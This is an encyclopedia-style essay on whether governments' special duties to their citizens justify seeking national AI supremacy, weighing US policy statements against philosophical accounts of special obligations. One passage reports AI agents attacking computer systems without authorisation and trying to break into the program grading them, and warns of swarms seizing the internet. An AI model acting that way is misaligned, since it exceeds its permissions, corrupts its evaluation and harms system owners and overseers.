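# Special obligations to compatriots as a justification for national AI supremacy

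## The argument from protecting citizens to AI supremacy

A special obligation is a duty that a person or institution owes to some people but not to everyone, because of a relationship, role, promise or past act. Parents have such duties to their children, and doctors to their patients. Most people believe that governments have them too. They think France must defend French towns and pay for French schools, for example, but few would say that it owes the same to Peru. Politicians and commentators use this belief to defend the pursuit of national supremacy in artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that a government's first duty is to keep its own people safe, and that AI will largely determine which countries are safe, so the government should gain and keep a commanding lead in AI.

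Americans have made the argument most openly, nearly always with China as the rival. But any government with citizens to protect, including China's, could use the same reasoning.

### Dominance as a stated aim

Dominance in AI has been an explicit goal of US policy since January 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in the field. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which contains more than 90 policy actions, according to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten. In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, describe a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's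 standards and gain the economic and military benefits. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable", citing prosperity and the protection of "our economic and national security". The word "our" shows that his reasons concern Americans.

Democrats have endorsed the same aim. On 6 November 2025 Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, and Tom Cotton, a Republican one, introduced a resolution in favour of American dominance in AI, with two more cosponsors from each party. The country's prosperity and safety "rests on our ability to win the AI race", Coons said in a statement from the Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025). He warned of better Chinese weapons, more cyberattacks on American industry, and a long-term threat to the economy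 and national security. The resolution, *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States' advantage*, calls American primacy a "national imperative" and China's efforts to overtake it "a clear and imminent threat".

The argument returned more forcefully in September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". According to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said winning would itself help deal with the risks. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had already called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead,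 Bessent says*. He went further in September, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", a remark that Elgan (2026) quotes and attacks in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*.

By then Coons was stressing the dangers. Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026) reports that he told CNN on 14 September that the country was "actively running into a crisis" and that he hoped Congress would respond before a disaster. He had not withdrawn his view of the race, and a person can consistently want to win it and fear where it leads.

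### The version of someone who fears the technology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds both views and has argued for them at length. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that companies must slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. One reason is that AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, so models could improve faster than anyone can learn to understand and control them. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

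Amodei proposes to put outside evaluators inside every leading company, then to have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and then to seek agreements with authoritarian governments to the extent that these can be verified. He says this should all leave the American lead intact. *The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage in which Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate the democracies by force, for instance with AI-driven drones.

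On Amodei's view, democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could take up to nine months to make their systems safe, but a tenth month would give up the lead. A larger lead would allow more time for caution, so even a very worried person has a reason to want one. This reasoning also explains advice in Amodei's earlier essay on the dangers of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his view that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry in those years.

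Bauschard, who writes on AI and education, finds this contradictory because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. The criticism is partly fair. It applies to Amodei's fear of Chinese drones, but not to his other fear, that Chinese developers would lose control of what they build.

Others think Amodei is too cautious. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against Amodei. Two months earlier, in *Trump sees the China threat*, the Republican congressman Brian Babin (2026) had urged America to do "whatever it takes" to win.

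### Basic terms

Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including building better AI. Loss of control means that such systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them.

AI supremacy is a lead in AI large enough for one state to override the resistance of any other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead sufficient for complete world domination. Supremacy therefore requires much more than first place in a ranking. Bauschard points out that one country can have the best model while another leads in robotics, manufacturing or the everyday use of AI, and that a gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. Coons and Cotton claimed in 2025 that American companies produced 43 to 120 times more computing power than their Chinese equivalents.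 Even a lead of that size in one ingredient had not given the United States the power to override China's resistance.

People use the word "winning" for at least three aims. Bessent warns about falling behind, Amodei wants to keep a lead, and Trump's call in the Action Plan for dominance that nobody can question or challenge comes closest to supremacy. A good case for not falling behind does not by itself justify supremacy, and much of the argument's popular appeal probably comes from treating the two aims as the same.

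Moral philosophers distinguish agent-relative reasons from agent-neutral ones. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it. For example, the principle "protect my citizens" gives an American official a reason to protect Americans and a Chinese official a reason to protect Chinese people. An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone has, such as the reason to prevent suffering, no matter who suffers.

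Many philosophers hold that duties not to harm people (negative duties) are stricter than duties to help or protect them (positive duties), and that we owe negative duties to strangers as much as to friends. A father may buy medicine for his own child before he gives money for a stranger's child, but he may not steal the other child's medicine. A government's duty to protect its citizens is mainly positive, but its treatment of foreigners in pursuit of AI supremacy may also involve negative duties.

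### The five premises

Officials seldom say how they get from the safety of citizens to dominance. Even after the Action Plan, as Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, observed, the task of developing a comprehensive national strategy was getting relatively little attention. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

- DUTY: A government owes its own citizens special protection.
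- PRIORITY: This duty lets the government prefer its citizens' interests to those of foreigners.
- COST: The burdens that the pursuit of supremacy puts on foreigners fall within what that priority allows.
- NECESSITY: Protecting citizens requires AI supremacy.
- SAFETY: Seeking supremacy makes citizens safer on balance, once the dangers of seeking it are counted.

The conclusion is that the government may, or on a stronger reading must, seek AI supremacy. DUTY and PRIORITY are moral claims. NECESSITY and SAFETY are mostly claims about technology and about how other states will behave. COST combines both kinds of claim, since judging whether the burdens are acceptable requires knowing what they are.

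DUTY is the premise that almost everyone in the public debate accepts, but it supports less than it seems to. A teacher owes her own pupils lessons that she does not owe the class next door, but that duty does not settle whether she may take the school's only projector every day for their sake. PRIORITY is an answer to that kind of question. The argument also needs COST, because somebody can accept both DUTY and PRIORITY and still think that PRIORITY has limits.

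COST covers several kinds of burden. Coons and Cotton want American companies to have access to the most advanced chips ahead of buyers in China and other countries under arms embargo, which means withholding a valuable good. Max Scott, a former US diplomat, argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that picturing AI development as a race divides the world into winners and losers and leaves out the concerns of countries that are not competing. Supremacy would also leave foreigners living under the power of a state they cannot vote for or resist. And if the leading state's developers lost control of their systems, people who never had a say in the project could die. A priority for citizens strong enough to justify the chip restrictions may be far too weak to justify imposing that risk.

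Defenders of the argument support NECESSITY by pointing to the stakes. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that keeping American military, intelligence and economic leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier". This claim is tentative and concerns leadership rather than protection, and researchers disagree about whether a lead in AI would be decisive at all. Elgan, a technology columnist, doubts that a lead would even last. He argues that American advances reach China through openly published models, hired talent, theft and the copying of capabilities from American systems, so faster American progress also speeds up China's.

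SAFETY can fail even when NECESSITY holds. An operation may be the only possible cure for a disease and still be likelier to kill the patient than the disease is. Trump's answer is that winning helps with the risks, and since he thinks the warnings are overblown, he sees little risk to weigh against the benefits. Amodei has a much harder case to make because he thinks the danger is large. Beall (2025), testifying before a House committee, wanted America to beat China commercially and militarily, but he said the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "cannot be won – only survived", and he was open to a treaty on it. Someone who agrees with Beall can accept both DUTY and PRIORITY and still oppose the pursuit of supremacy, purely for the sake of American citizens.

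### Two other arguments for winning

People who defend the race often move from the protection of citizens to the claim that one particular country's victory would be best for the whole world. In a single document, Coons and Cotton appeal to national security and also write that American dominance would let the United States "shape the world's future on a foundation of democratic values". Amodei combines the two claims in the phrase "for the United States and the world".

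The claim that an American victory would be better for the world rests on agent-neutral reasons. If it is true, a Kenyan has as much reason as a Texan to hope for an American victory, and special obligations to compatriots are irrelevant. The argument from protecting citizens does not depend on which country is better governed, so a Chinese official could make it almost word for word. An American who finds it convincing in Washington but outrageous in Beijing is probably relying on the claim about the world. That claim may well be right, but it needs separate evidence, mainly about how the winner would treat everyone else.

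Another shortcut, denying that morality binds states at all, would also defeat DUTY. If states have no moral duties, a government has no moral duty to protect its citizens, just as it has none to foreigners. "Whoever wins AI wins" is easily read as expressing this view, on which states seek power because they must and it is pointless to discuss what they owe foreigners. But someone who appeals to a government's sacred duty to its people cannot consistently answer an objection about COST by saying that ethics has no place in world politics. A more careful version holds that morality binds a state only toward its own citizens. That is an extreme form of PRIORITY, in which a foreigner's interests count for nothing, and it needs a defence like any other moral claim.

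### May and must

The argument can conclude either that a government is permitted to seek AI supremacy or that it has a duty to. If seeking supremacy is only permitted, a government does nothing wrong by giving it up, but if it is a duty, a government that gives it up fails its people.

A duty is harder to establish than a permission because it needs NECESSITY in the strict sense that nothing short of supremacy would protect citizens adequately. A permission needs only a weaker claim, such as that supremacy would protect them better than the alternatives. It still needs some claim of this kind because NECESSITY and COST are connected. If two policies protect citizens equally well and one is harder on foreigners, the citizens' safety gives no reason to choose the harsher one, and even a generous PRIORITY cannot excuse the extra burden.

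Whether supremacy is a permission or a duty matters when someone proposes a deal. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, on guardrails and common standards for the most capable models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. If supremacy is only permitted, Trump may trade some of the American lead for Chinese restraint. If it is a duty, he may do so only where the agreement would protect Americans at least as well as supremacy would, in which case supremacy was not necessary. Babin's "whatever it takes" is stronger than either reading because it removes every limit on the means. None of the five premises supports that, since COST is itself a limit.

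## Why people might owe more to fellow citizens

Hardly anyone in the debate over AI disputes DUTY, the premise that a government owes its own citizens special protection. Philosophers disagree about where such a duty could come from, and the answer matters because the source of a duty affects what it requires. A woman who borrowed money from her neighbour must pay it back, but the loan gives her no reason to help him win a lawsuit.

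A government can favour its citizens by paying for their schools and pensions, by defending them against attack, or by trying to put them ahead of everyone else. AI supremacy is an extreme case of the last. Even if Americans should pay for one another's schools, it doesn't follow that America should be able to overpower China.

### What belonging to a group adds

In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, a lecture given at the University of Kansas, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (1994) discusses associative duties, the special duties that come from being part of a group or relationship, such as a family, a trade union or a nation. He aimed to describe how people ordinarily understand these duties and to explain why they puzzle even people who accept them. He did not try to prove that the duties are genuine.

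As special obligations are ordinarily understood, a woman should sacrifice more to help her brother than to help a stranger. If she can help only one of them, she may have to choose her brother, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent. Some people also think she may harm a stranger, or violate his property rights, to get her brother something he badly needs, although she may not do the same for another stranger. Scheffler notes that this idea is more controversial, but a defender of AI supremacy may well need it if the pursuit of supremacy harms foreigners or puts them in serious danger.

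Group ties may also strengthen the duty not to harm. Scheffler describes the driver of a runaway trolley who must steer towards either his brother or a stranger. On this view, he ought to spare his brother. By the same reasoning, a politician who believes Americans come first has an especially strong reason not to endanger Americans with American technology.

### Basic duties and derived duties

Non-reductionists think that membership of a group can create a duty by itself. In their view, a man should help his friend because she is his friend, and no further explanation is necessary. Reductionists derive every special duty from a more general duty, such as one to keep promises, return benefits or do good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, reductionism has become a minority position, mainly because it fits badly with how people think about their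 friends and families. Its appeal is that it explains partiality without giving up the idea that everyone counts equally.

Some philosophers justify special duties by their consequences. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that the world goes better when people look after those close to them, partly because people come to expect such care and suffer when they don't get it. Robert Goodin treats special duties as a way of dividing up the duties we have to everyone. But this kind of justification fails when favoring those close to us no longer has better results. Suppose a man can do his friend some good or do a stranger slightly more good, with no further effects on his character or the friendship. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, must tell him to help the stranger, but most people think the friendship should count for something.

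This example is less convincing when it involves fellow citizens rather than friends. Few Americans would feel they had betrayed a compatriot by giving to a hospital in Malawi that could do slightly more with the money. So a person can reasonably be a non-reductionist about friendship but a reductionist about nations.

Others derive special duties from consent, partly to answer what Scheffler calls the voluntarist objection. Special duties are burdens, and the objection is that nobody should have to bear them without having done something to take them on. Most people get their citizenship at birth. Why should a woman in Michigan who never agreed to be an American have to do more for strangers in Arizona than for strangers across the river in Ontario?

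John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey that government. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that silence counts as consent only if people know their consent is in question, it is clear how they could give or refuse it, and refusing would not be extremely harmful to them. Modern states do not meet these conditions, since hardly anyone thinks of driving on a public road as agreeing to obey the government, and people who emigrate can lose their jobs, homes and friends.

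If consent can't ground special duties between citizens, a voluntarist can conclude that there are none. But the same reasoning would rule out most duties to parents and siblings, whom nobody chooses, and most people would sooner give up voluntarism. Scheffler describes common moral opinion as holding that "we can never simply wipe the slate clean", however much we later choose for ourselves. This is a good reply, but it only shows that some unchosen ties can bind us, so defenders of DUTY still have to explain why citizenship is one of them.

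### Relationships worth having

In later work, Scheffler gave a positive argument for special duties, which Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) set out and criticise in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* He argues that people have good reason to value some of their relationships for their own sake, and not only for what they get out of them. Valuing a relationship in this way partly means seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person that one would not do for just anyone. So people who have good reason to value their relationships also have good reason to accept special duties. This can apply to relationships they did not choose, such as a woman's relationship with her sister. But valuing a relationship is not enough to create a duty. If a wife values her marriage to an abusive husband without good reason, the marriage gives her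 no duty to him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example in which some neighbours start a reading group and declare everyone in the area a member. One well-read resident has reason to value being a member, because she would enjoy the meetings and improve them, yet she does nothing wrong by staying at home. Scheffler could reply that she has no real relationship with the group until she takes part in it. This reply would support duties between citizens, because they do take part in a common life by paying taxes, voting and living under the same laws. But citizens have a much thinner relationship than family members do, and the argument does not establish how much weaker their duties should be.

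Andrew Mason (1997) argues in *Special Obligations to Compatriots* that citizenship is good in itself because citizens belong as equals to a body that controls much of their lives, and they can help decide what it does. He also thinks that giving priority to fellow citizens' needs and taking part in public life are part of being a citizen, much as loyalty is part of being a friend. One objection is that friends know and like each other, while each American is a stranger to nearly all the others. The best reply is that equal standing does not depend on acquaintance. A citizen who is too poor to see a lawyer, or cannot read well enough to follow an election, lacks that standing even if nobody dislikes him. David Miller makes a related case for nations, but he says in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005) that partiality must leave room for human rights and fair dealing with outsiders.

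The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set stricter conditions. He thought that members of a community have associative duties only if they see those duties as special to the group, as owed by each member to every other, and as expressing concern for everyone's well-being. The group's practices must also show equal concern for all its members. Critics point out that a white supremacist organisation could meet all these conditions. It seems wrong to say that its members owe each other help with their cause, so these duties must depend on the group's aims as well as its members' loyalty to each other.

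These accounts support providing fellow citizens with schools, health care and legal aid, since people without them can hardly live together as equals. They also support defence against attack, because a conquered people no longer governs itself. A commanding lead in AI is harder to justify this way, because citizens can govern themselves as equals without being able to overrule anyone else. If one state could override every other, people elsewhere would lose much of the control over their own affairs that makes citizenship valuable on Mason's account. An American may still care most about American citizenship, but she cannot defend power over other countries by appealing to the value of equal citizenship.

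Valuing a relationship can give people reason to seek an advantage over others. A man may coach his friend for a job interview, even though another candidate will lose out if the coaching works. By analogy, a government may help its country's AI companies compete. But this does not show that it may pursue AI supremacy, just as permission to coach a friend does not imply permission to help him gain the power to overrule every other candidate.

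Abizadeh and Gilabert argue that relationships create duties only within moral limits. Friendship matters because people need it to live well, but outsiders' lives matter equally, so nobody can appeal to the value of friendship while ignoring how a particular friendship affects everyone else. They distinguish relationships with an immoral basis or purpose, which may create no special duties, from decent relationships that happen to conflict with the needs of outsiders. Citizenship is normally a decent relationship, so Americans have real duties to each other, but they must weigh those duties against the claims of other people.

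### Living under the same laws

Michael Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, tries to justify special treatment for fellow citizens without first assuming that anyone may be partial to them. He begins with a liberal concern for everyone's autonomy, meaning the ability to shape one's own life. A state restricts autonomy on a large scale by collecting taxes, deciding who owns what, and punishing people who disobey. It therefore owes a justification to everyone it coerces, including for the economic rules it enforces. A poor American can ask why American law leaves her with so much less than her neighbour, but she cannot ask the Canadian government the same question about a rich Canadian, because she does not live under Canadian law. Blake can thus count everyone as an equal and still think that inequality within a country raises a problem of justice that inequality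 between countries does not.

In *The Problem of global justice*, Nagel (2005) adds that citizens in a sense jointly author the laws that coerce them, since the state acts in their name. In *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, Miklosi (2016) tries to supply the reasoning behind this. On his reconstruction, an inequality is unjust only if someone is responsible for it. Millions of people can produce a large gap between rich and poor by buying, selling and hiring, without any of them doing anything wrong. If they are unconnected individuals, nobody is responsible for the gap, but if they belong to a group that can make and enforce decisions centrally, the group can be responsible. A state is such a group, so citizens share responsibility for what its laws produce and must be able to justify the results to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International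 Distributive Justice* (2013), Nagel accepts that we also have humanitarian duties to prevent foreigners from starving or being murdered, but denies that foreigners have a claim of justice to equal shares.

An influential objection is that states coerce foreigners too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples: border guards stop migrants by force, powerful countries invade others or secretly depose their governments, and poor countries must follow World Trade Organization rules or risk losing access to global markets. Blake's defenders can reply that a guard who turns a migrant away does not go on to tax him and regulate his work for decades, as a state does with its citizens. This is a fair point, but it makes the difference between citizens and foreigners a matter of degree.

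Other critics make broader objections. Caney argues in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality* that egalitarian principles apply worldwide and do not depend on a coercive state. Miklosi argues that Nagel's own view of authority should lead him to apply justice to the whole system of states. A reviewer for the Mises Review complains that Nagel gives people no reason to set up a coercive state. That complaint seems weaker, since nearly everyone already lives in one.

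Blake and Nagel wrote about shares of income and wealth, and their arguments bear most directly on welfare and public services, but they can also extend to defence. A state that bans private armies and makes people pay for its own has taken away their main means of protecting themselves, so it should protect them. But this reasoning covers a Nigerian student in Boston as much as an American one, because both live under the same laws. *The Special-Obligations Challenge to More Open Borders* separates relations that come with shared residence, including subjection to the same coercive state, from the civic relations of shared citizenship. Coercion gives a government duties to its residents, whether or not they are citizens.

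The coercion accounts may even count against the leading state's case for AI supremacy. With a large enough lead, it could threaten foreigners into accepting its terms on trade, security or their own domestic laws. The more it did this, the more its relation to them would resemble its relation to its own citizens, and the stronger their claim to a justification would be on Blake's reasoning.

On a strict reading, Nagel's view implies that foreigners would have no claim of justice against a leading state that ruled them by plain threats and never claimed to act in their name. Nagel could still condemn much of what the state did on humanitarian grounds. But most of us would think that having no say makes these people's treatment worse, and it is odd to count this as a reason to owe them less.

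### Shared goods and shared risks

Andrea Sangiovanni derives equality from reciprocity among the people who keep the state going, rather than from coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By paying taxes, obeying the law and serving in public roles, they together produce basic collective goods, above all protection from physical attack and a stable system of property. Nobody could build a career or a business without these goods, so the people who provide them owe each other a fair return. Even if a state lost its power to coerce, its citizens would still owe each other this return as long as they kept supporting the state.

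Accounts based on contribution do not easily explain what citizens owe to people who cannot contribute much, such as someone with a severe disability, or why they would owe less to foreigners who do contribute. American AI companies, for example, depend on advanced chips made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands. Sangiovanni can say that people who produce something together across borders owe each other a fair share of it, but that this is usually less than fellow citizens owe each other. It is unclear how much less they would owe if AI made with foreign help became central to American security.

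Of all these accounts, Sangiovanni's gives the most direct support for protection from attack, because security is one of the goods that citizens produce together. Families in Nebraska and Maine who pay for the army all have a claim to its protection. But a claim to a fair share of the country's security does not determine how much power the government should acquire over other countries. Similarly, villagers who pay for a fire brigade owe each household a prompt response to a fire, but they do not owe anyone control over the next village's water supply.

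In *States of Risk*, Richard Vernon (2007) argues that fellow citizens should favour each other because they run the same risks, not because they benefit each other. States can abuse their people. Voters and officials can make bad choices that everyone has to live with, and societies can press their members to conform. Citing the political scientist R. J. Rummel, Vernon notes that governments have killed more than four times as many of their own people as enemies have. Since citizens expose each other to these dangers by supporting a common state, they have reason to take each other's interests seriously.

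This account also avoids part of the problem with contribution, because a disabled man who cannot work is as exposed to a brutal police force as anyone else, and perhaps more so. But Vernon accepts that his argument for favouring compatriots would fail if political societies stopped imposing distinctive risks on their members. He also thinks the argument supports a demanding duty to aid other societies.

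Vernon's account supports courts, civil liberties and a welfare state, all of which make it safer to live under a government. It supports defence less directly, and it gives citizens a reason to be wary of AI supremacy. A government that could overpower every foreign state could probably also watch and control its own people more closely than any government has before. Judging by Vernon's figures, governments are often most dangerous to their own people.

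The AI race also spreads the risks of political choice beyond borders. If American voters choose a bad tax policy, it mostly harms Americans, but if American officials choose to race and companies then lose control of their systems, people in Brazil and Indonesia could die as well. Brazilians face much the same danger as Americans but have no vote. Vernon's reason for favouring compatriots is therefore weakest for the decision to race, which matters most here.

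### The distributive objection

Scheffler sets out another objection, which critics make on behalf of outsiders. He imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no ties to one another and owe each other the same things. A and B then join a club, and their membership gives them duties to put each other first. C now has a weaker claim on A and B than before, but they have as strong a claim on him as ever because he has no associates of his own. Critics ask why A and B, who already enjoy a membership that C lacks, should also gain a stronger claim to help than he has.

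The problem gets worse if A and B are rich. C could form a club with other poor people, but they would have little to give each other, while A and B went on sharing their wealth between themselves. The objection has particular force for nations because their governments have such unequal means. Nearly everyone has a country that puts them first, but a Kenyan's claim on Kenya secures much less protection than an American's claim on the United States.

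Citizens of the leading AI power are in the position of A and B. They already have a rich economy, a strong army and the leading AI companies. According to figures that Coons and Cotton gave in 2025, the United States had an enormous advantage over China in computing power. Most other countries have far less than China. If associative duties require Americans to use these resources mainly for each other, those duties direct the benefits of AI to people already well placed. If the duties also require Americans to extend their lead, they worsen everyone else's position.

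One reply is that good relationships are among the best things in life and depend on people putting each other first. Scheffler thinks critics can answer that outsiders have interests too, so the value of a relationship at most permits its members to favour each other within limits, and does not explain why they are required to. The appeal to good relationships is also much less convincing for AI supremacy than for friendship. A friendship could hardly survive if the friends never gave each other's interests any priority, but fellow citizenship does not depend on a commanding lead in AI, since Americans were fellow citizens for more than two centuries without one.

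The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a better reply, which is that new duties do not have to reduce old ones. A woman who marries owes her husband a great deal that she did not owe him before, but she can still owe strangers as much as she did. Members of a group also have to help each other, so they may be no better off on balance. This reply works for much public spending. A new clinic in Ohio does not have to leave Kenyans worse off, provided that Americans still do whatever they owe to Kenyans.

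It cannot work for supremacy, because one state can have the power to override others' resistance only if the others lack the power to resist. Defensive uses of AI vary in how much they threaten other countries. A program that finds and repairs weaknesses in American hospital computers makes patients safer without endangering anyone abroad, but a drone force that Americans regard as defensive may seem threatening to the country next to its base.

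The distributive objection does not refute DUTY. Scheffler himself thinks loyalty and equality both have real authority and people have to find a way to accommodate both. Abizadeh and Gilabert suggest asking how important the relationship is, how badly off the outsiders are, and whether helping one's associates means harming outsiders or only failing to help them. They think some special duties can limit how much help we owe strangers, but "have no force whatsoever" against duties not to harm. All three questions create difficulties for AI supremacy, because citizenship is a weaker tie than family, many of the outsiders are much poorer, and a reckless race could kill them.

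### What citizens owe and what governments owe

Most of these philosophers explain what citizens owe one another, whereas DUTY concerns what a government owes its citizens. A citizen may owe her fellow citizens taxes, jury service and some thought for their interests when she votes, but not a missile defence system, which only an organisation like a government can provide.

We might think of the government as the means by which citizens carry out their duties to each other. On that view, it has no more freedom in dealing with foreigners than its citizens have. If a Texan may not rob a Kenyan to pay for her neighbour's operation, a senator she elects may not do it for her.

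Officials may also have duties that come with their jobs, as doctors do. The voluntarist objection, that people have special duties only if they accept them voluntarily, has little force against a senator, who campaigned for the position. But a job can include expectations that its holder has no moral reason to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the commandant of a Nazi concentration camp, whose role came with many such expectations. An official who says that her job is to put Americans first still has to show that the job, as she understands it, is morally permissible.

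Dworkin's requirement that associative duties run between individual members also affects what officials may claim. A government owes protection to particular people, such as a patient whose hospital has lost its records in a cyberattack or a family living near a military base, but it does not owe the country a particular rank. The "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance Trump calls for is a rank, and DUTY supports it only if reaching it would make people like these safer.

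## Special duties as a way of dividing responsibility among states

A government can owe its citizens special protection even if nationality has no moral value of its own. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the political philosopher Robert Goodin derives this obligation from duties that everyone owes to everyone. He thinks states divide responsibility for the world's people much as a hospital divides its patients among its doctors. On this view, an American official may still spend nearly all her working life serving Americans, but the duties owed to everyone limit what she may do for them.

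### What a state may do to its own people

Goodin starts with cases in which citizens are treated worse than foreigners, contrary to the usual assumption that special treatment means better treatment. He takes long-established legal principles as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, using domestic law for what a state may do to citizens and international law for what it may do to foreigners. A British government that needs ships for a distant war may requisition one from a British owner, with compensation, even if the ship is in Dutch waters. Except in an extreme emergency, it may not take a Dutch ship, even in British waters. A state may dam a river wholly inside its borders, even if this harms citizens downstream, but not a river that flows into another country. It may let a factory pollute its citizens' air, but not if the fumes drift across the border.

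Goodin also cites an American law that capped the liability of companies running civilian nuclear reactors at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and spread fallout into Canada, the United States could not, under international law, have used that cap to limit what it owed Canadians.

Citizens get a great deal from their state that foreigners do not. The state must protect them from attack, even when they are abroad, and ensure that they have basic necessities. It may also reserve the vote and many public jobs for them.

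If citizenship simply magnified the duties we have to everyone, a government would have stronger duties both to help citizens and not to harm them. Goodin finds that only the duty to help is stronger. Citizenship may also create new duties, as a lease gives a landlord a duty to house his tenant, but new duties should add to the old ones, so they don't explain why a citizen would lose her protection against a factory's fumes.

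Some of these cases may have a simpler explanation, which is that citizens can vote against a government that lets a factory poison their air, while people across the border can only hope that their own government complains. But this explanation also gives foreigners a claim to more careful treatment, and it fits AI at least as well as factories. A government that lets its AI companies take risks with its own people can't assume that it may let them take the same risks with foreigners.

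### Why a country is not a club for mutual benefit

We might explain the whole pattern by thinking of a country as a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Citizens pay taxes, serve in the army and put up with the dam because each gains on the whole from a system that places such burdens on everyone. Foreigners get none of the benefits, so the club may not make them carry the burdens. Goodin thinks the usual accounts of special duties have to rely on this idea to fit the legal facts.

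He rejects the mutual-benefit account because countries do not choose their members by what they contribute. Guest workers may contribute to a country for decades while its government refuses them many of the rights of citizens, whereas a club for mutual benefit would admit them. Such a club would also expel people with severe disabilities, which is a difficulty for any account based on contribution. A defender could reply that borders roughly pick out people who benefit each other, and that checking everyone's contribution would cost too much. That may excuse some mistakes, but states exclude guest workers whose contribution is obvious and keep citizens who will certainly never contribute as much as they receive.

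The choice between these views matters for AI because, if a country were a club for mutual benefit, its government would wrong its own taxpayers by protecting foreigners who could give nothing in return.

### The lifeguard

A drowning at a crowded beach illustrates Goodin's own account, the assigned responsibility model. Everyone on the beach has a duty to help, but if hundreds plunge in at once, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the general duty to rescue the swimmer becomes her special duty. She has it because someone gave her the job, and she needs no tie to the swimmer. Similarly, a patient does better with one doctor who knows his case than with a small share of every doctor's time.

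Goodin calls special duties "distributed general duties". He thinks borders divide the general duty to look after people among states, so that each government is responsible for its own people. People would be worse off, in his view, if every government tried to look after everybody. Historical accident determined most of these assignments, but he thinks they can serve their purpose however they came about.

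Dividing responsibility among states explains this legal pattern without treating each state as a club for its members' mutual benefit. Kenya is responsible for looking after Kenyans, so France ordinarily doesn't have to help them. But France must not injure them, and Kenya may demand redress if it does. Kenya may also ask Kenyans for sacrifices that help it look after all of them.

### When the assignment stops working

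Goodin argues that a state may press its own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone has a protector. He compares states to lawyers, who may argue one-sidedly for their clients as long as everyone has a lawyer. Governments that want to concentrate on their own citizens must therefore make sure that other people have competent protectors too.

When somebody has no protector, or has one that can't or won't protect her, responsibility for her returns to everyone else. Goodin's main example is the refugee, whom he compares to a hospital patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error. All the doctors are responsible for that patient. States must likewise find the refugee a home between them, though no particular state has to take her in. If a state has too many people and too few resources to protect them, others should send resources, and states that can't cope should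 be "reconstituted or assisted". Goodin thinks the present assignment of responsibilities works so badly that giving priority to compatriots is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong". PRIORITY, the premise that a government may prefer its citizens' interests to those of foreigners, therefore holds only while the division of labour also works for foreigners.

Goodin's model implies another limit that applies to technology races, although he was not writing about them. If a state may look after its own people because other states look after theirs, it may not take away the other states' ability to do so. A lifeguard who cut her colleague's rope could hardly deny responsibility for the swimmers he was watching. A state may still seek some advantages, just as a hospital may hire a surgeon whom another hospital also wanted. But if one state had AI supremacy, all other governments could protect their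 people from it only as long as it allowed them to.

A defender of supremacy may answer that the leading state might never use this power. That restraint would make supremacy less harmful, but it would not remove the problem. A defendant is badly represented if the prosecutor can dismiss the defence lawyer, even if the prosecutor has not yet done so.

### Institutions that carry duties

The philosopher Henry Shue published a related argument, *Mediating Duties* (1988), in the same issue of *Ethics*. According to a blogger's notes on the paper, Shue argues that a right held by everyone does not give everyone a duty to fulfil it. For example, no adult can feed every child, though all children have a right to food. Duties not to harm remain universal because one person can fulfil them towards everyone, but people have to share out duties to help. Shue wants institutions to carry these duties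 because uncoordinated efforts by individuals achieve little. Goodin treats nationality as one such institution.

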